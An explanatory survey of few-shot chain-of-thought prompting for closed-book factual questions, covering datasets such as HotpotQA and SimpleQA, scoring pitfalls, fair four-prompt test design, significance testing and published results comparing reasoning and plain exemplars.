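# Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting for closed-book factual questions

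## Closed-book questions, exemplars and chains of thought

Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting is a way of putting a question to a large language model, a program that continues a text piece by piece using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. The prompt gives a few solved examples, each with its reasoning written out before the answer, and ends with the real question. The model tends to follow the same pattern, writing some reasoning and then an answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google introduced the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). It first became known for its results in school arithmetic, where it more than doubled the scores of the largest models on a standard set of word problems.

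Chain-of-thought prompting suits arithmetic because a word problem contains nearly everything needed to solve it. It is much harder to predict whether worked reasoning in the prompt also helps with a question like who won a certain prize in 2010, where there is nothing to work out and the model has no search engine or document to consult.

### Answering with the book closed

In closed-book question answering, the model receives only the question. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) named the task in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, comparing it to an exam that a student sits without notes. Most earlier systems had text to draw on. In reading comprehension, a system gets a passage that contains the answer. In open-book answering, it first searches a collection such as Wikipedia and then answers from what it finds. A closed-book model has to take every fact from its parametric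 knowledge, which is what it can state from its trained weights alone. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, tested a model on the same kind of yes/no question with a relevant passage (open-book) and without one (closed-book). One sample question is whether an Oyster card, London's prepaid travel card, works at Epsom station. The open-book prompt includes a paragraph about the station that places Epsom outside the Oyster zone. In the closed-book version, the model has to have learned this in training. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model answered 89.7% of such questions correctly with the passages and 71.3% without them. Guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right, so the loss is larger than the 18-point difference makes it look.

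A model can get a closed-book question wrong because it never stored the fact or because it can't recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls these failures of encoding and recall. In its example, a model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The model has stored the fact but can recall it for only one of the two questions. Accuracy scores don't distinguish this failure from ignorance, and readers may not notice either one, since Roberts and colleagues noted that their model invented realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

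### One question, three prompts

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built the HotpotQA dataset from Wikipedia. One of its questions is, in effect, "Which government position did the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* hold?" Answering it requires two facts, that Shirley Temple played the part and that she later served as US Chief of Protocol. Multi-hop questions like this one require joining two or more facts, while single-fact questions require only one stored fact, such as a date or a name.

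The plainest approach is direct prompting, which asks for the answer alone. Other prompts add exemplars, meaning solved examples placed before the real question, or an instruction to reason. Wang and colleagues wrote four exemplars for HotpotQA, one of which asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. With that exemplar as the sample, the prompts look like this:

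| Prompt | Before the Corliss Archer question | After it | What the model should write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot direct | Four solved questions with bare answers. For Oberoi: "The answer is Delhi." | Nothing | An answer of a few words |
| Few-shot chain of thought | The same four, with reasoning. For Oberoi: the family belongs to the Oberoi Group, and the Group's head office is in Delhi. "The answer is Delhi." | Nothing | Reasoning, then an answer in the same form |
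| Zero-shot chain of thought | Nothing | "Let's think step by step." | Reasoning, from which a second prompt draws the answer |

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the zero-shot method, which calls the model twice. The first call collects the reasoning. The second feeds the question and that reasoning back with a cue such as "Therefore, the answer is" for the model to complete. Exemplars make the second call unnecessary, because each already ends in the form that the scoring script parses.

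Wang and colleagues show two closed-book replies to the Corliss Archer question. The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace, and any fact given in it is an intermediate fact. In one trace, the model identified Shirley Temple Black, listed her ambassadorships to Ghana and Czechoslovakia, and answered "Ambassador". In the other, it identified her, described her as the first woman to serve as Chief of Protocol, and answered "Chief of Protocol".

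The dataset's reference answer is "Chief of Protocol". The usual metric here is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if its normalised text (lower case, without articles or punctuation) equals a reference answer, so "Ambassador" scores zero. That seems harsh, because the Wikipedia text behind the question lists both jobs and the question as worded has more than one good answer. Exact match also ignores the trace. The successful trace gives a year for Temple's appointment, and the score would be the same if that year were wrong.

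Two replies to one question also show that a model's answers vary when a program samples them, that is, draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Self-consistency takes advantage of this by sampling several reasoning traces and taking the most common final answer; Wang and colleagues sampled 40. Another measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each sample is independently right with probability *p*, then for that question

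pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and a question that the model gets right one time in ten has a pass@10 of about 65%. So a high pass@k means that the right answer is within reach. Someone who asks once still gets it one time in ten.

### What an exemplar teaches

An exemplar with reasoning shows the model both the form of answer that the test expects and a way of reasoning towards one. The form alone can help a great deal, and the clearest early evidence comes from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it closed-book with no exemplars, with one, and with several (typically between 10 and 100). All the exemplars were plain questions and answers. The last column gives the scores of a contemporary open-book system that its developers had trained for the task and equipped with a search over 21 million documents.

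| Correct answers (%) | No exemplars | One exemplar | Several exemplars | Open-book system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |

Adding exemplars without reasoning to the prompt doubled GPT-3's score on Natural Questions. The exemplars probably didn't supply the missing facts, since a few dozen random quiz questions are very unlikely to contain the answers to thousands of others. Brown and colleagues suspected that the style of the questions and answers in Natural Questions and WebQuestions was unfamiliar to GPT-3, and that the exemplars let it adapt. Some of the gain may also come from better recall, since a series of short factual answers cues the model to produce more of them, but the two effects can't be separated using these scores.

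Automatic scoring can reject a correct answer because of its form. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers to Natural Questions that the automatic scoring had rejected. Twenty were correct but phrased differently from the reference ("April 15" against "April 15th"), and another twenty were correct but missing from the reference list.

Kojima and colleagues tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions. With no exemplars and no reasoning, the model scored 12.7% under one wording of the cue for the final answer and 54.3% under the plain "The answer is". Random guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% most likely reflects replies that the scoring script could not read as a yes or a no. Zero-shot chain of thought scored 54.8% and 52.3% under the corresponding cues. Its 54.8% is 42 points above the lower direct score but only half a point above the higher one, so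 the apparent benefit of reasoning depends heavily on the baseline. The natural baseline for few-shot chain of thought is few-shot direct prompting with the same exemplars minus their reasoning, because this keeps differences in the rest of the prompt from being mistaken for an effect of reasoning.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text. A base model may follow a question with another question, as web text sometimes does, and exemplars show that an answer should come next. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained to follow requests, so a sentence of instruction can do much of what exemplars did for GPT-3. Kojima and colleagues tested 17 models, including both kinds.

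Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that lead to verifiably right results), to write a reasoning trace before answering, even when the prompt has no exemplars or "step by step" instruction. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, point out that earlier training of this kind used mathematics, coding and question answering with access to outside text. None of it rewarded reasoning for closed-book recall, so any effect on recall was a by-product.

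Users can switch off the reasoning in some reasoning models. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared three of these models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off, which holds each model's stored facts constant. This design tests trained reasoning without exemplars, so a gain in accuracy from switching reasoning on does not show that four worked examples would do the same for a model without that training. Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, use the word "thinking" for both the trained reasoning of GPT-5 and Gemini and the chain-of-thought prompts they gave GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3.

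### The question sets

Several of the datasets in this literature began as open-book tests. Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and BoolQ all came with documents, and closed-book researchers simply leave the documents out. The ones that turn mostly on single facts are these:

- Natural Questions collects real queries to Google's search engine, with answers from Wikipedia.
- TriviaQA takes its questions from quiz-league websites.
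- SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short questions, each with one indisputable answer, from OpenAI. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, considered TriviaQA and Natural Questions too easy for the models of the day, and kept a question only if at least one of four model replies to it was wrong. A grading model marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted.
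- SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned selection of 1,000 of those questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, removed near-duplicates (119 of the originals asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded) and questions whose sources disagreed. Their classifier labelled 3.7% of the remainder as needing reasoning and 7.3% as multi-step.
- EntityQuestions generates its questions from fixed templates, so the wording is easy and any difficulty lies in recall. Gekhman and colleagues used 1,000 of them, drawn from four types of fact.

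Others ask for more than one fact, or for a judgement:

- HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Many run through what Yang and colleagues call a bridge entity: to find when the singer of Radiohead was born, one must first arrive at Thom Yorke. Not every question is truly multi-hop, and Yang and colleagues set aside some 18,000 mostly single-hop ones as an easy part of the training data.
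- Bamboogle is small, with 125 two-hop questions. According to *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023), people wrote them by hand from Wikipedia, and a Google search does not answer them directly.
- StrategyQA asks yes/no questions that leave the necessary steps unstated. Would a pear sink in water? One has to think of density first.
- BoolQ consists of yes/no questions such as whether Iran and Afghanistan speak the same language.
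- FEVER presents short claims based on Wikipedia, which the model must label as supported, refuted or impossible to settle on the evidence.

### Why the answer is not obvious

Writing out a chain of thought cannot retrieve a fact that the model did not store during training. For example, one SimpleQA question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the answer is Michio Sugeno. If the model never stored that name in connection with that award, the best it can do is make a good guess.

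The limit is not strict, because a model can sometimes derive an answer from facts it does store. One question in SimpleQA Verified is about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, which a model can work out if it has stored their birth dates. Calderon and colleagues treat derived answers as less reliable than stored ones, and found them less common.

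Intuitively, reasoning should help with multi-hop questions because a language model generates each word based on all the text so far, including its own. Once the model has written "Shirley Temple", the rest of the Corliss Archer question becomes an ordinary question about Shirley Temple. At least in arithmetic, the reasoning needs to come before the answer to help. When Wei, Wang and colleagues put the reasoning after the answer in their chain-of-thought exemplars, the models did about as well as with no reasoning.

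Single-fact questions have no intermediate steps to reason through, and Gekhman and colleagues call the usefulness of reasoning on them "highly counterintuitive". Reasoning could still help, however. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a student asked for the tenth decimal of pi in a closed-book exam. The student has almost certainly never read a sentence stating that fact, but can recite 3.1415926535 and read off the 5. A model might likewise reach a fact by first writing something closer to the form in which the fact appeared in its training data.

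The same mechanism can also lead the model to a wrong answer. Nothing checks an intermediate fact before the next sentence builds on it, so a trace that begins with the wrong actress will go on to describe that actress's career. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts in traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model. Traces with a false fact led to a correct answer less often than those without one, and this held on average even among traces for the same question.

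## Setting up a fair test of reasoning exemplars

Written reasoning can help a model recall a fact, but it can also lead the model to a wrong answer. The only way to find out which happens more often is to count correct answers with and without the reasoning. This comparison is easy to get wrong, because the two prompts may differ in more than the reasoning, or the scoring may favour one style of reply. Either mistake can raise or lower the score by ten points for reasons that have little to do with what the model can recall.

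### Four prompts

The test has to vary whether the prompt contains exemplars independently of whether the model reasons before it answers. Combining these two choices gives four prompts, all tested on the same questions.

| | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| **No exemplars** | Zero-shot direct | Zero-shot chain of thought |
| **Exemplars** | Few-shot direct | Few-shot chain of thought |

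You can make the exemplars for the bottom row by writing them with reasoning first and then deleting only the reasoning, as Wang and colleagues did. On 1,000 closed-book HotpotQA questions, PaLM scored 28.9% by exact match with reasoning exemplars and 27.1% with the same exemplars without the reasoning, so the reasoning added 1.8 points. Zero-shot chain of thought scored 17.1%.

Leaving out one of these prompts would have changed the conclusion. Without few-shot direct prompting, a tester would compare 28.9 with 17.1 and attribute almost 12 points to the worked reasoning, although plain exemplars account for most of that gain. Without few-shot chain of thought, the tester would compare 17.1 with 27.1 and conclude that reasoning lowers the score by ten points. The test should include zero-shot chain of thought because a one-line instruction might work as well as exemplars that somebody has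 to write.

Wang and colleagues reported no zero-shot direct score on HotpotQA, so nobody can tell from their results how much the plain exemplars helped by themselves. Nor can anyone tell whether reasoning gains more from exemplars than from the bare instruction, which is a difference of differences:

(few-shot chain of thought − few-shot direct) − (zero-shot chain of thought − zero-shot direct)

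The exemplars also must not give away any test answers. Public question sets overlap more than one might expect. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) compared the 3,610 test questions of Natural Questions with 10,000 of its training questions and discarded 310 test questions that asked for a fact already in the training questions. With four exemplars, a tester can check for this by searching the test set for the names in them.

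### Keeping reasoning out of the direct answers

Models often reason even when the prompt asks for a bare answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) obtained direct answers in two ways. For a "requested" answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without working. For a "forced" answer, they wrote the opening of the model's answer and cut the model off after 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the prompt forbade working, the 29 open-weight models in the main comparison still gave long answers about a third of the time on school arithmetic.

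The choice of baseline greatly affects the measured gain from chain of thought. With its reasoning mode off, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from zero-shot chain of thought on competition mathematics when compared with requested direct answers, and 16.0 points when compared with forced ones.

Plain exemplars largely stop the unrequested reasoning. On school arithmetic, five solved questions with bare answers cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%. These exemplars lowered accuracy by 5.67 points when answers were requested, because they removed reasoning that had been helping, but raised it by 2.87 points when answers were forced. In the crossed design, the few-shot direct prompt therefore probably gets direct answers and the zero-shot direct prompt may not, so the bottom row of the table is the safer comparison.

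It is unclear how far this applies to closed-book questions. The HotpotQA questions in the study came with ten passages each, and long replies were often just long names, so reply length was a poor sign of reasoning. For closed-book questions, it makes sense to read a sample of the direct replies as well as measure their length. Forcing the answer by starting the model's reply is also a useful check, although it can change how the model answers.

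If users can turn off a model's trained reasoning, the tester can run all four prompts with it off and again with it on. Ariel and colleagues note that the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer allow users to turn it off. For those models, the test can only show whether exemplars add anything to that reasoning.

### The same decoding for every prompt

Decoding turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, which makes a test close to repeatable. All four prompts need the same decoding setting, whether greedy or sampling, and a length limit that leaves room for the reasoning to finish. Wang and colleagues allowed 128 tokens on HotpotQA. A trace that hits the limit before reaching "The answer is" scores zero, even if its reasoning was good.

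A fair test compares a vote over reasoning traces with a vote over the same number of direct answers. With self-consistency over 40 traces, PaLM reached 33.8% on HotpotQA, 6.7 points above few-shot direct prompting. But the direct prompt had only one greedy attempt, and when both methods had one, the gap was 1.8 points. Yang, Zang and colleagues tested voting without reasoning by taking the most common of 32 direct answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and it gained very little over a single answer. So voting probably would not have closed the gap for PaLM either, but only running the test would confirm that.

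### What counts as a right answer

Exact match gives no credit to a right answer inside a longer phrase. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the reply's words that are in the reference answer, and recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the reply:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer to the Corliss Archer question is "Chief of Protocol" and a model replies "Chief of Protocol of the United States". After normalisation drops "the", three of the reply's six words match the reference, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Exact match gives zero, which is too strict. F1 can be too lenient with dates. If the reference is "14 March 1879", the wrong reply "14 March 1878" also gets 0.67.

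Ma and Hewitt, in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, scored answers by exact match and by a looser method. In the looser method, GPT-5-mini extracted one answer from each reply, and the reply counted as correct if the extracted text contained a reference answer. Extracting one answer kept a model from scoring by listing several guesses. On Natural Questions, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, tested without exemplars, scored 6.0% by exact match and 30.7% by the looser method, so exact match rejected about four in five of the answers that the looser method accepted.

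They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions. They also tried adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt of the trained model.

| Change to GPT-OSS-20B | Exact match (%) | Extracted answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training, Natural Questions | 6.0 → 18.2 (+12.2) | 30.7 → 34.9 (+4.2) |
| Training, HotpotQA | 7.5 → 17.0 (+9.5) | 25.5 → 27.6 (+2.1) |
| Training, SimpleQA | 1.8 → 3.3 (+1.5) | 3.5 → 4.1 (+0.6, not significant) |
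| "Step-by-step" cue after training, Natural Questions | 18.2 → 15.1 (−3.1) | 34.9 → 36.5 (+1.6) |

The training reward explains much of the disagreement. A reply earned 1 point if it matched the reference exactly and half a point if it only contained it, so the model learned to answer briefly as well as correctly. Around 8 of the 12.2 points on Natural Questions most likely come from brevity.

The last row is more worrying for anyone testing prompts because both changes are statistically significant but have opposite signs. A tester would conclude that the cue hurts recall if they had only the exact-match score, but that it helps if they had only the extracted answers.

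Exemplars show the model what form the answer should take, so exact match will also tend to favor prompts with exemplars over prompts without them. It should distort the comparison between reasoning exemplars and plain ones much less, since both kinds end in the same form.

The usual alternative is a model grader, which takes the question, the reference and the reply and labels the reply right or wrong. Yang, Zang and colleagues checked theirs, Qwen2.5-72B, against human judgements of 200 replies. Its labels matched the human judgements on 92% of them, and all 16 disagreements were replies that the humans judged right and the grader marked wrong.

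The grader's errors were uneven. It wrongly rejected 11 of the 100 replies from models before reinforcement learning and 5 of the 100 from models after it. The humans counted 56 right answers before training and 64 after, a gain of 8, while the grader counted 45 and 59, a gain of 14. With samples this small, the difference may be chance. Still, a strict grader can inflate a gain when one method's replies are easier to judge, and replies with reasoning may well be easier or harder to judge than replies without it.

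One precaution is to score answers with more than one method. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave closed-book models the first token of the right answer and measured how many errors this fixed. On a sample, their model grader agreed with author-checked labels 93% of the time. They also repeated the scoring with F1 and with an exact match that accepts alternative names, and the gains held for every model and language.

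A grader also has to decide how to count refusals. Calderon and colleagues divide the number of correct replies by the number of correct and incorrect replies, which leaves out refusals and partly right answers. These made up less than 5% of their data, so the choice hardly mattered, but it would matter if one prompt made a model decline more often. Suppose that on 1,000 questions a direct prompt gets 300 right and 700 wrong, while a reasoning prompt gets 280 right, 420 wrong and 300 replies of "I don't know". The reasoning prompt scores 28% on all questions, compared with 30% for the direct prompt, but 40% on the questions it attempted, compared with 30%, so a report should give both figures.

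Ranking prompts by pass@k can reverse their ranking by accuracy. If a model with one prompt always gets half of the questions right and never gets the other half, its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 50%. If another prompt gives the model a 20% chance on every question, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@10 is 89%. On yes/no questions, pass@k is nearly useless because five random guesses include the right answer 97% of the time.

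### The baselines in *Search-R1*

These scoring problems are relevant to some often-reported numbers that seem to show reasoning prompts hurting recall. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a search engine. For comparison, they ran instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models closed-book, with both a direct prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt, and scored all the models by exact match.

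| Exact match (%) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, direct | 10.6 | 28.8 | 14.9 | 2.4 |
| 3B, chain of thought | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| 7B, direct | 13.4 | 40.8 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| 7B, chain of thought | 4.8 | 18.5 | 9.2 | 23.2 |
| 14B, direct | 19.8 | 53.1 | 21.7 | 16.0 |
| 14B, chain of thought | 19.0 | 49.5 | 26.9 | 43.2 |

The 3-billion-parameter model lost nearly nine in ten of its correct TriviaQA answers when it reasoned. A likely explanation is that the scoring script often failed to find a short answer at the end of the reasoning, since reasoning itself is unlikely to have hurt recall that much.

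Jin and colleagues prompt their own system to mark its answer with a pair of tags. For the baselines, they give neither the chain-of-thought prompt nor the rule for extracting an answer from the reasoning. They cite Wei, Wang and colleagues for chain-of-thought prompting but call the setting zero-shot, so the baseline prompt probably had no exemplars.

Yang, Zang and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Their reasoning prompt required a line beginning "Final answer:", and a model graded the replies. Across their three models, they found uneven improvements from reasoning over direct answers, and no collapse like the one in the table.

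The collapse also disappears in larger models. At 14 billion parameters, reasoning scored within a point of direct answers on Natural Questions and ahead of them on both multi-hop sets. Larger models may follow formatting instructions better or reason better, and these scores don't distinguish between the two. The 3B and 7B losses are therefore poor evidence that reasoning harms recall. The 14B figures are more believable, though they are also exact-match scores.

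### Testing whether a small gain is luck

Suppose that the scoring is sound and that, on 1,000 questions, direct prompting gets 300 right and reasoning gets 320. Since both prompts answered the same questions, the right tool is McNemar's test, which Ma and Hewitt also used. It needs the full breakdown (these numbers are invented):

| | Reasoning right | Reasoning wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct right** | 230 | 70 |
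| **Direct wrong** | 90 | 610 |

The 840 questions on which the prompts agree carry no information about which is better. On the other 160, reasoning gained 90 and lost 70. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 160 would be as likely to fall one way as the other. The test statistic is

(gained − lost)² / (gained + lost) = (90 − 70)² / 160 = 2.5

which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.11. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. With 4,000 questions at the same rates, reasoning would gain 360 and lose 280, the statistic would be 80² / 640 = 10, and *p* would be about 0.002. A two-point gain on 1,000 questions is weak evidence, and the same gain on 4,000 is fairly strong.

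The two accuracies aren't enough to run the test. If reasoning had gained 25 questions and lost 5, the totals would still be 300 and 320, but the statistic would be 13.3 and *p* below 0.001. When a paper publishes only accuracies, readers have to guess how many questions both prompts answered correctly.

Even when a paper doesn't report how many questions both methods answered correctly, the worst case can sometimes be calculated. Bamboogle has 125 questions, so the 7B scores in *Search-R1* correspond to 15 correct with direct answers and 29 with chain of thought. The least favourable case is that no question was answered correctly by both methods, so chain of thought gained 29 and lost 15. McNemar's statistic is then 14² / 44, or about 4.5, which gives a *p* of about 0.035. The gain therefore passes the usual 0.05 threshold whatever the overlap. However, the paper has 21 such comparisons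 (seven datasets at three model sizes), and one result at that level among 21 would not be surprising.

McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent, but the SimpleQA questions about Colombian municipalities are not, because a prompt that helps with one of them will probably help with many of the others.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Some reference answers are out of date, as happens with questions about who currently holds a post, and others are only one of several valid answers. *A²Search* (2025), a method for training question-answering systems, criticizes standard benchmarks for assuming a single right answer and replaces the usual score with one that accepts several. Calderon and colleagues tried to remove such questions in advance. They kept only facts that do not change over time, used a model with Google Search to look for questions with more than one answer,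 and discarded a fact if any of its questions failed the check. This reduced about 5,000 candidate facts to about 2,200.

Bad reference answers can bias the comparison between the two prompts. They affect both equally if both prompts lead to the same answer. But a model that reasons may consider more candidates and settle on a valid alternative, as in the trace that ended with "Ambassador" for the Corliss Archer question, and then the error counts against reasoning only.

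The paired design makes grading errors quick to check. In the example above, a person needs to read only the 160 questions on which the prompts differ, without seeing which prompt produced which answer. If 15 of the 70 losses turn out to be valid alternative answers, and the direct answer was also acceptable in 5 of the 90 gains, the count becomes 85 gained and 55 lost, the statistic rises to 6.4 and *p* falls to about 0.01. Since graders mostly err by rejecting good answers, a sample of the 610 questions that both prompts "missed" is also worth checking.

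### Other exemplars might give another result

A small *p*-value means that the result would probably hold up on other questions of the same kind, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold up with other exemplars. Wang and colleagues varied the number of exemplars on ANLI, a task where the model judges whether one statement follows from another. Reasoning exemplars scored 3.7 points higher than plain ones with three exemplars, 0.3 points lower with six and 2.9 points higher with nine. Rewording the template around the six exemplars turned the 0.3-point deficit into a gain of 1.8 or 1.9 points. ANLI isn't a recall task, but swings of this size could erase the gain on HotpotQA, which was 1.8 points and came from one set of four exemplars.

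A separate experiment kept the exemplar questions fixed and replaced one piece of human-written reasoning at a time with reasoning generated by PaLM. Accuracy changed substantially and was often higher with the generated reasoning.

The remedy is to draw several sets of exemplars, run the reasoning and plain versions of each, and treat each set's gap in accuracy as one measurement. If five sets give gaps of +4, +1, −2, +3 and 0 points, the average is 1.2 with a standard error of about 1.1, which is too uncertain to call a gain, even though the +4 set alone could easily pass McNemar's test.

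Anyone who wants to use the best of the five has to choose it on one group of questions and measure it on another, because the top scorer in a small comparison is usually partly lucky. Ariel and colleagues took a similar precaution with prompt templates, choosing them on one draw of 24 and testing those choices on a second, held-out draw.

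## Reasoning exemplars against plain exemplars: the direct comparisons

In 2022 and 2023, several research groups ran the safer half of the four-prompt test. They gave a model the same exemplars with and without their reasoning, then asked it questions without providing a passage or search engine. The models included PaLM, GPT-3 and Flan-T5. None was a reasoning model, so the results mainly reflect the exemplars, although Flan-T5's instruction training had included some worked reasoning. Developers have since replaced these models, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest. They show how much worked reasoning in the exemplars changed the answers of models that rarely reasoned unless prompted to.

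### Commonsense and sports questions at different model sizes

Wei and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on three sets of questions that rely on background knowledge: StrategyQA without its documents, sports understanding, and CommonsenseQA. Sports understanding, from the BIG-bench collection of language-model tasks, asks whether a sentence is plausible, for example "Joao Moutinho caught the screen pass in the NFC championship." The worked reasoning is that Moutinho plays soccer and the NFC championship belongs to American football, so the answer is no. CommonsenseQA asks everyday questions with five options, such as where Sammy should go to find people (populated areas, rather than a desert or a roadblock).

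The team wrote the reasoning by hand and took one greedy answer per question. The table shows how many points reasoning added to the score with plain exemplars. LaMDA is an earlier Google model, and the last two rows are for OpenAI models.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 2 billion parameters | −0.6 | −7.4 | +8.2 |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | +1.3 | −7.3 | +2.1 |
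| LaMDA, 68 billion | +7.1 | +2.6 | +22.3 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | +4.3 | +3.0 | +26.3 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | +5.1 | −2.1 | +20.1 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | +2.7 | +5.0 | +21.5 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | +1.8 | +9.2 | +14.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | −6.0 | −0.5 | +12.8 |
| code-davinci-002 | −4.4 | +6.1 | +26.8 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only once a model is large enough. The StrategyQA results fit this, since reasoning lowered the small models' scores and raised those of the large LaMDA and PaLM models. But some of the small models' losses probably came from badly formed output. The 8-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 46.8% with reasoning, which is worse than guessing, and Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves or never reached an answer that a script could read. The sports understanding results don't fit the conclusion. Reasoning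 raised the smallest PaLM model's score from 55.1% to 75.2%, a larger gain than the largest PaLM model's.

The same prompts also affected large models differently. On StrategyQA, they added either 7.0 or 9.2 points for PaLM and nothing for text-davinci-002, and Wei and colleagues left the reason open. The PaLM figure is uncertain because the paper's main text gives the score with reasoning as 75.6%, while its full results table gives 77.8%.

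Two further experiments on sports understanding help to explain the gain. Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning in the exemplars to after the answer, to test whether it helps simply by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. They also replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, to test whether a longer reply helps by giving the model more computation before it answers. The 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 59.5% with plain exemplars and 85.8% with normal reasoning, but only 63.0% with the reasoning after the answer and 61.6% with the dots. Changing the order of the exemplars moved these scores by two or three points, so neither variant was clearly better than plain exemplars. The model apparently had to write the intermediate facts before it answered.

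Who wrote the reasoning mattered less. Two other team members wrote their own reasoning for the same exemplars, and their versions scored 75.4% and 81.1%. Scores varied by ten points between writers, which is a large spread, but all three versions scored far above the plain exemplars.

### One answer per question on PaLM and GPT-3

Sports sentences are artificial, and most of the facts behind them are familiar. Wang and colleagues tested PaLM on question sets closer to ordinary factual questions. Reasoning exemplars raised its F1 on HotpotQA from 36.8% to 39.8%, a slightly larger gain than the 1.8 points in exact match described in the previous section. They also raised its accuracy from 71.3% to 74.2% on BoolQ without the passages, and from 84.4% to 86.4% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science. But on ARC, a set of school science exam questions, accuracy fell from 95.9%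 to 95.3% on the easy part and from 87.1% to 85.2% on the hard part.

Wang and colleagues also ran BoolQ with the passages included. Reasoning exemplars then lowered the score by 4.3 points, from 89.7% to 85.4%, whereas they raised it by 2.9 points on the same questions when the model had to supply the fact itself. This is what one would expect if reasoning helps the model recall stored facts, but each condition used only one set of exemplars.

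As on HotpotQA, the instruction to think step by step did much worse than any exemplars on BoolQ and OpenBookQA, scoring 55.4% and 67.6%. Wang and colleagues observed that without exemplars PaLM was less likely to finish with a plain yes, no or option letter, even when the cue for the answer listed the choices. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from the format of the answers and is weak evidence of what PaLM could recall.

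They then repeated part of the experiment on code-davinci-002. Wei and colleagues call this model Codex and use "GPT-3" only for text-davinci-002, while Wang and colleagues call it GPT-3. Accuracy rose again on BoolQ, from 69.9% to 73.5%, but fell on OpenBookQA, from 81.4% to 80.4%, and on the hard part of ARC, from 85.9% to 83.6%.

Results differed again for a third model, text-davinci-002, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested as a baseline in *Boosting Language Models Reasoning with Chain-of-Knowledge Prompting*. Reasoning exemplars lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on OpenBookQA and raised it by 1.7 on the hard part of ARC. They also raised BoolQ accuracy by 1.4 points, but from 53.6%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. The StrategyQA, sports understanding and CommonsenseQA figures in the same table match those of Wei and colleagues (2022) to the decimal, so the two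 papers report the same experiment for those three datasets.

### Closed-book baselines in papers about search

Two more comparisons come from papers about giving models a search tool. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had PaLM alternate between reasoning and searching Wikipedia, using exemplars that contained thoughts, searches and search results. They removed the searches and results to make a closed-book baseline with reasoning, then removed the thoughts as well to make a plain baseline. The score with reasoning was higher than the plain score on HotpotQA (29.4% against 28.7%, with six exemplars) and lower on FEVER (56.3% against 57.1%, with three).

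FEVER is an awkward test for a closed-book model. One of its three labels means that Wikipedia lacks the evidence to settle the claim, and a model without access to Wikipedia can't check that, however long it reasons. Yao and colleagues also point out that a true claim and a false one may differ only slightly in wording.

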